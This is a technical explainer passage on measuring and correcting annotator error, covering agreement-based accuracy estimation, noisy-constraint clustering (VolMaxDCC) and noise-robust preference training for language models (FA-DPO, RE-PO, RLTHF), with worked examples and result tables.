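The third step can overrule a majority. Suppose half of all pairs belong together, and two annotators are right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair. A third annotator is strict and says "same" to 60% of the pairs that belong together and to only 1% of the others. If the strict annotator says "same" and the other two say "different", the probability of these answers is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024 if the pair belongs together and 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064 if it does not. "Same" is therefore 79% likely to be right. If all three answers were reversed, "same" would be 87% likely to be right, because the strict annotator's "different" is weak evidence when they also say it to 40% of the pairs that belong together.

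It may seem surprising that anyone can measure accuracy without an answer key, but patterns of agreement reveal it. Take three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, each equally accurate on both kinds of pair. Two people with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If all three people are right more often than wrong, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 70% for Carla.

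If each annotator can have different error rates for pairs that belong together and pairs that don't, three annotators are still just enough to estimate those rates. Their answers provide seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns (two error rates per annotator and the share of pairs that belong together). Two annotators provide only three frequencies for five unknowns.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

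The same agreement rates would appear if Ana, Ben and Carla were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The method therefore has to assume that people are mostly right.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem in practice. Suppose one pair in ten gives everyone the wrong impression, and the annotators otherwise behave as before. They still agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of pairs, so the method still estimates accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but the true figures are 82%, 74% and 66%. The method also tends to assign the misleading pairs the wrong answer with high confidence.

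The workers who separated frogs from butterflies would look accurate because they agreed with one another about the narrower groups. A high miss rate alone does not cause this problem, as long as it is random which workers miss which pairs.

Questions with known answers can expose shared mistakes, including those that cycle checks miss. If Ana answered 200 such questions, chosen at random from the real task, her error rate of 18% would usually be clearly distinguishable from the method's estimate of 10%.

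### Confusion between groups

For clustering, Nguyen and colleagues use a confusion matrix whose rows and columns are groups of items instead of answers. They assume that people misjudge a pair mainly because they put one of its items in the wrong group.

Suppose an annotator mistakes a wolf for a dog 30% of the time and makes no other mistakes. The annotator then says "same" for 30% of wolf-dog pairs. The annotator says "same" for two wolves only when recognising both or mistaking both for dogs, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This one confusion produces false must-links between two groups and false cannot-links within one of them, while pairs of cats have no errors.

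This explanation is less convincing when the two items are side by side, because someone who sees two similar wolves can say "same" without knowing what either animal is. But the program estimates B, a table of how often people say "same" for each combination of groups, rather than the confusions themselves. This table can also represent someone who is simply strict about what counts as the same.

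The method, VolMaxDCC, trains a neural network to give each item a probability of belonging to each group, and fits B at the same time. If f₁ and f₂ are the lists of probabilities for two items, the predicted chance of a "same" answer is f₁ᵀBf₂, the average of the entries in B weighted by those probabilities. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded answers.

The answers alone aren't enough to tell whether annotators are confused or items are ambiguous. Suppose there are two groups of items, and people say "same" for 82% of the pairs within a group and 18% of the pairs across groups. We would see exactly these rates if every item belonged clearly to one group and annotators misread each item 10% of the time. We would also see them if annotators made no errors and every item were a blend, 90% one group and 10% the other.

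Nguyen and colleagues settle this by adding a term that rewards the network for spreading the items' probabilities as far apart as possible, a quantity they call volume. This favours clear groups and attributes the inconsistency to the annotators. They prove that the method then recovers every item's group, apart from the groups' names, under several conditions:

- the items' group memberships are varied enough, which is easiest to satisfy if each group has some clear examples;
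- the annotators' confusion still leaves a way to tell the groups apart, so they can't treat two groups identically;
- the network is flexible enough to represent the true grouping;
- training finds the solution with the largest volume among those that fit the answers best;
- the number of answers on random pairs grows without limit.

The frogs and butterflies would violate the model, because the chance of a "same" answer depends on both the group and the kind of animal within it.

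Each method received judgements on about 10,000 pairs from a collection of 10,000 images in ten groups. The table shows the share of images placed in the right group at the highest error rate tested for each collection. The last row uses answers from Mechanical Turk workers.

| Images | Wrong answers | k-means | Same network without B or the volume term | C-IDEC | VolMaxDCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
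| STL-10 | 15.0% | 71% | 56% | 57% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9% | 78% | 68% | 73% | 82% |
| ImageNet-10 | 11.2% | 85% | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| ImageNet-10, human answers | 23.1% | 84% | – | 91% | 95% |

With the machine-made answers, C-IDEC and the uncorrected network both did worse than k-means, which ignores the answers, while the corrected network did better. However, those answers suited the model because every error came from confusing groups. An imperfect classifier assigned each image to a group, and the answer for each pair was derived from the two assignments.

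VolMaxDCC again did best in the last row, which is better evidence about people. But Nguyen and colleagues did not report the uncorrected network's result there, so we can't tell how much of VolMaxDCC's four-point lead over C-IDEC comes from modelling the errors. The human errors also seem to have been unusual. If the pairs were random and the groups equal in size, only 10% of the pairs belonged together, so more than half of the errors must have been false "same" answers.

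Gribel, Gendreau and Vidal (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Clustering with Inaccurate Pairwise Annotations*, also estimate a must-link rate for every combination of groups. They use a stochastic block model, a network model in which the chance of a link between two items depends only on their groups. They combine this with a simple model of the items' features in which each group forms a round cloud of points. Researchers with a rough idea of the annotators' accuracy can add it as a prior, which pulls all the rates towards the values implied by that accuracy.

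This flexibility needs more data as the number of groups grows, since two groups require three rates and six require 21. In tests on artificial data with 200 items and answers that were 90% accurate, 400 answers raised the average score for two groups from 0.48 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. For six groups, the score rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, or to 0.45 with the prior. When accuracy was 80%, using 100 answers made the clusters for six groups slightly worse than using none.

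These tests could not show the benefit of separate rates, because Gribel and colleagues generated errors at one uniform rate. Estimating separate rates therefore put the model at a disadvantage.

### A flip rate for every pair of replies

For preference labels, Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability for each pair of replies. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts this probability from three kinds of feature:

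- **Length:** the average length of the two replies and the difference between them.
- **Perplexity:** how predictable the language model finds the replies, again as an average and a difference.
- **Margin:** the average of the two scores that the model gives the replies, and the gap between them.

A logistic formula turns a weighted sum of these features into a flip probability ε. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability m of being the better reply, the chance of seeing that label is

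(1 − ε)m + ε(1 − m),

and training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. The strength with which a label pushes the model towards the recorded winner is then

(1 − 2ε)m(1 − m) / ((1 − 2ε)m + ε).

| Flip probability | m = 0.05 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.12 |

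A label that is almost certainly wrong according to the model has much less influence than in ordinary DPO. At a flip probability of one half, labels carry no information and have no effect. Above one half, training favours the response recorded as the loser. Neither cDPO nor rDPO can selectively reverse one group of labels.

If FA-DPO were given the flip rate of 0.8 for the misleading pairs in the earlier patterned dataset, it could recover the 90% preference for reply A, even though only 26% of the labels favoured A.

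The flip probability ε is hard to estimate. If 26% of the recorded labels prefer A, the true preference for A could be 90% with ε = 0.8, or equally 26% with no flips. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the true preferences if the flip probabilities are correct. They also prove that it finds the correct flip probabilities quickly if the model's preferences are already accurate, so each proof assumes the other's conclusion.

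The program first trains the flip model on the language model's early predictions, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. It then trains the two models in turn. In one test, leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy from about 98% to between 77% and 85%.

FA-DPO also can't represent the common bias towards long replies, because it uses the size of the length difference but ignores which reply is longer. It can still learn that people make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly. When the better reply is the longer one, a length bias can also enlarge the majority that prefers it, which no flip probability can do.

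### What the experiments with FA-DPO tested

All of the added flips were simulated. Xu and colleagues used a random formula based on the replies' features, flipped every label for which it gave a value of at least 0.8, and left the rest unchanged. They adjusted the formula so that between 10% and 40% of labels were wrong. To make the task more realistic, they let FA-DPO use only the length features in these tests.

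The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, scored the better reply higher after training. The "best rival" is the most accurate of five other methods at each setting.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Best rival | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
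| HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO learned to recognise the flipped group, and it did similarly well with two larger models. These results show how much a correction can achieve when simple features determine which labels are wrong, but people's mistakes may be harder to predict.

The rows without added flips contain only whatever errors were already in the data. In those rows, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO on UltraFeedback, but its replies did no better when another AI model compared each method's replies with the starting model's (FA-DPO won 66.9% of comparisons and DPO 67.0%). UltraFeedback's labels also tell us little about people, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains.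 On HH_Golden, every method except SimPO and rDPO reached at least 98.8% accuracy without added flips, so little error was left to correct.

### Human error or model error?

When a model disagrees with a label by a large margin, either the model or the annotator may be wrong, and the margin doesn't show which. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the more comforting answer being better on a group of medical questions, but 80% of the labels correctly favour the less comforting one. A flip probability of 87.5% would reconcile the model's probabilities with the labels. If the features identify these questions, for example because the replies are long, FA-DPO can learn that flip probability for them, which treats the annotators as usually wrong and leaves the model's error uncorrected.

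This outcome may not occur if other labels teach the model better medical judgement, or if the features don't separate the medical questions from the rest. But the method needs information about which side is right, and the disagreement itself doesn't provide it.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, tie the flip rate to the annotator instead of the replies. They adapt Dawid and Skene's steps to datasets with only one label per pair by letting the language model's prediction stand in for the missing annotators. If an annotator is right with probability η, the chance that a label is correct is

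w = mη / (mη + (1 − m)(1 − η)).

For an annotator who is 90% reliable, the probability w that a label is correct is 0.9 if the model gives both items an equal chance of being better (m = 0.5), but only 0.5 if the model gives the recorded winner a 10% chance. Training then counts the label as a preference for the recorded winner with weight w and for the loser with weight 1 − w. The program then moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability towards the average w of that person's labels.

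RE-PO and FA-DPO give a label the same influence on training when the flip rate is the same, but they differ in what the rate depends on. RE-PO treats each person's errors as uniform, so it can identify a careless annotator but not a careful one who favours long replies. It also assumes that every pair has one correct preference, so an annotator with unusual taste can look unreliable.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. They tested the method on a benchmark that scores how often a model's replies beat reference replies, with an adjustment for length:

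| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, one assumed annotator | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, one assumed annotator | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, 227 human annotators | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, 227 human annotators | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The gains with MultiPref are the most relevant here because people provided the labels. But the researchers did not compare estimating a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators with estimating one shared reliability. The average gain was no larger with many annotators than with one assumed annotator, so the benefit may come mostly from giving less weight to labels that are unlikely under the model.

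The largest gain also depended on the starting value for reliability. With Mistral and one assumed annotator, starting at 0.9 gave the 35.5% in the table. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%, which would shrink the improvement over DPO from seven points to less than three.

### Asking people about the doubtful labels

Developers can also send disagreements to people instead of letting the model settle them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with labels from an AI model, trains a reward model on them, and sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. It keeps the labels with strong support, asks people about a batch of those with little support, and automatically reverses those the reward model rejects most strongly. It then trains a new reward model on the revised labels, counting each human answer several times, and repeats the process.

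On HH-RLHF, agreement with the reference labels rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o alone to 89.6% after humans relabelled 6% of the data. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they relabelled 7%. These gains depended on the human labels. In a related test on HH-RLHF, five rounds without them raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%. This suggests that a margin can help find doubtful labels even when it can't correct them.

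However, the "human" answers in this experiment came from the datasets' existing labels, not from new annotation. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. They used the resulting labels both as the human corrections and as the reference for accuracy.

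Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues defend changing the labels by showing that a language model trained on the changed labels gave better replies: its win rate on HH-RLHF rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. The changes may well have corrected more labels than they made wrong. But they also made the reference labels easier for another reward model to learn, and they relied on a full set of human labels, which a real project would be trying to avoid collecting. The 6% therefore probably understates the effort needed with real people.

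People would also make more mistakes on the pairs that the method selects. The researchers observed that wrong human labels are concentrated among the hard pairs, which is partly why they changed the labels. A real project might need several careful answers for each selected pair.

### Better answer options

Some corrections are easier to make before collecting answers. For example, a single "don't know" button can be replaced with two buttons, "neither is closer" and "I can't tell". Suppose the bird-song participants had used "neither" for 90% of their warranted "don't know" answers and "can't tell" for 80% of the unwarranted ones. The weight of "neither" against a true "yes" would have been about 3.0, about twice the 1.52 of the single button. A "can't tell" would have been slight evidence that a definite answer was correct.

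Those percentages are invented, and people may find the distinction hard. The best evidence that finer options can help comes from the firearm examiners. Their inconclusive answers were far more informative when they could report some disagreement between the marks. An extra button takes little time to use, but each additional answer adds another column of error rates to estimate.

Asking how sure people are has a similar effect. In the signal detection model with a sensitivity of 2 and equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, an answer of "same" or "different" alone provides 0.37 bits. If people also say "sure" when their impression is more than one unit from the criterion, the answer provides 0.45 bits. A "sure same" multiplies the odds that the items belong together by 22, and an unsure "same" multiplies them by 2.5. The extra click is worthwhile if it increases the time per answer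 by less than about a fifth.

Annotators' stated confidence can be misleading. Wen and colleagues found that people were more often certain about wrong answers after the model had been trained. It is therefore safer to treat "sure same" and "unsure same" as separate answers in the confusion matrix, and learn their weights from the data, than to assume that someone who says they are 90% sure is right 90% of the time. People also differ in what they call sure, so each annotator may need a separate matrix.

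### Swapping, repeating and checking

Randomising the order of two replies requires no extra judgements. Showing the same pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements but also provides information about individual answers. In the earlier example of a rater who is undecided half the time and then usually picks the reply shown first, 52% of the swapped pairs would get contradictory answers if the two answers were independent. The rater would pick the reply shown first both times in 41% of cases and the reply shown second both times in 11%, and this imbalance reveals the bias towards the first position.

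Repeating some questions measures an annotator's consistency without an answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose this for preference labels in *How Humans Help LLMs*, because annotators can legitimately disagree with experts. In their model, an annotator either considers a pair carefully or picks at random.

Repeated questions can be cheaper than expert checks because a company may need far fewer of them to detect a careless annotator. Suppose a careful annotator gives the same answer to 90% of repeated questions and agrees with an expert on 75% of questions. Someone who takes care only 80% of the time would give the same answer to about 76% and agree with the expert on 70%. To detect this person four times in five, while wrongly accusing one careful annotator in twenty, the company would need about 35 repeated questions or 480 expert checks. The advantage of repeats would be smaller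 if careful annotators changed their answers or agreed with experts more often.

Annotators can be consistent without being accurate. Someone who always picks the longer reply would pass a repeat test perfectly, and so would someone who always picks the first reply, unless the repeat also swaps the order. Annotators may also remember their previous answer if the repeat comes too soon.

Known-answer checks, or golden questions, can catch some people who are consistently wrong. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary ones. To find them, they select the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain, and they suggest that experts review the selection. On most of the six datasets they examined, the predictions matched the existing labels for over 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

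They tested two such questions on 90 paid annotators who had to choose the safer of two replies. Half the annotators got ordinary-looking golden questions, and the other half got the same questions with an explicit instruction about which reply to select. Everyone also judged seven other pairs. Annotators who passed both checks earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
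|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the groups slightly better, by 11 points instead of 7. With 45 people in each half and seven judgements per person, that difference could easily be due to chance. Either kind of check added two questions to every seven useful ones.

Longer tests improve incentives only slowly when there is a pass mark, because annotators who expect to pass comfortably can relax until they are only just above it. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the company's loss from being unable to observe effort then shrinks like 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that pay proportional to the average score can make this loss shrink like 1/n. By these formulas, increasing the checks from 25 to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of 2.4 with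 a pass mark and 4 with proportional pay.

Golden questions are better for finding careless annotators than for estimating a confusion matrix. They are chosen to be clear, so they contain few of the lookalikes and close calls that careful people get wrong. Error rates measured on them will therefore be too low for the rest of the data. To correct the labels, researchers need a random sample of ordinary questions, including the hard ones, with answers from a more reliable source. This costs more per question, and for many preferences no more reliable source exists.
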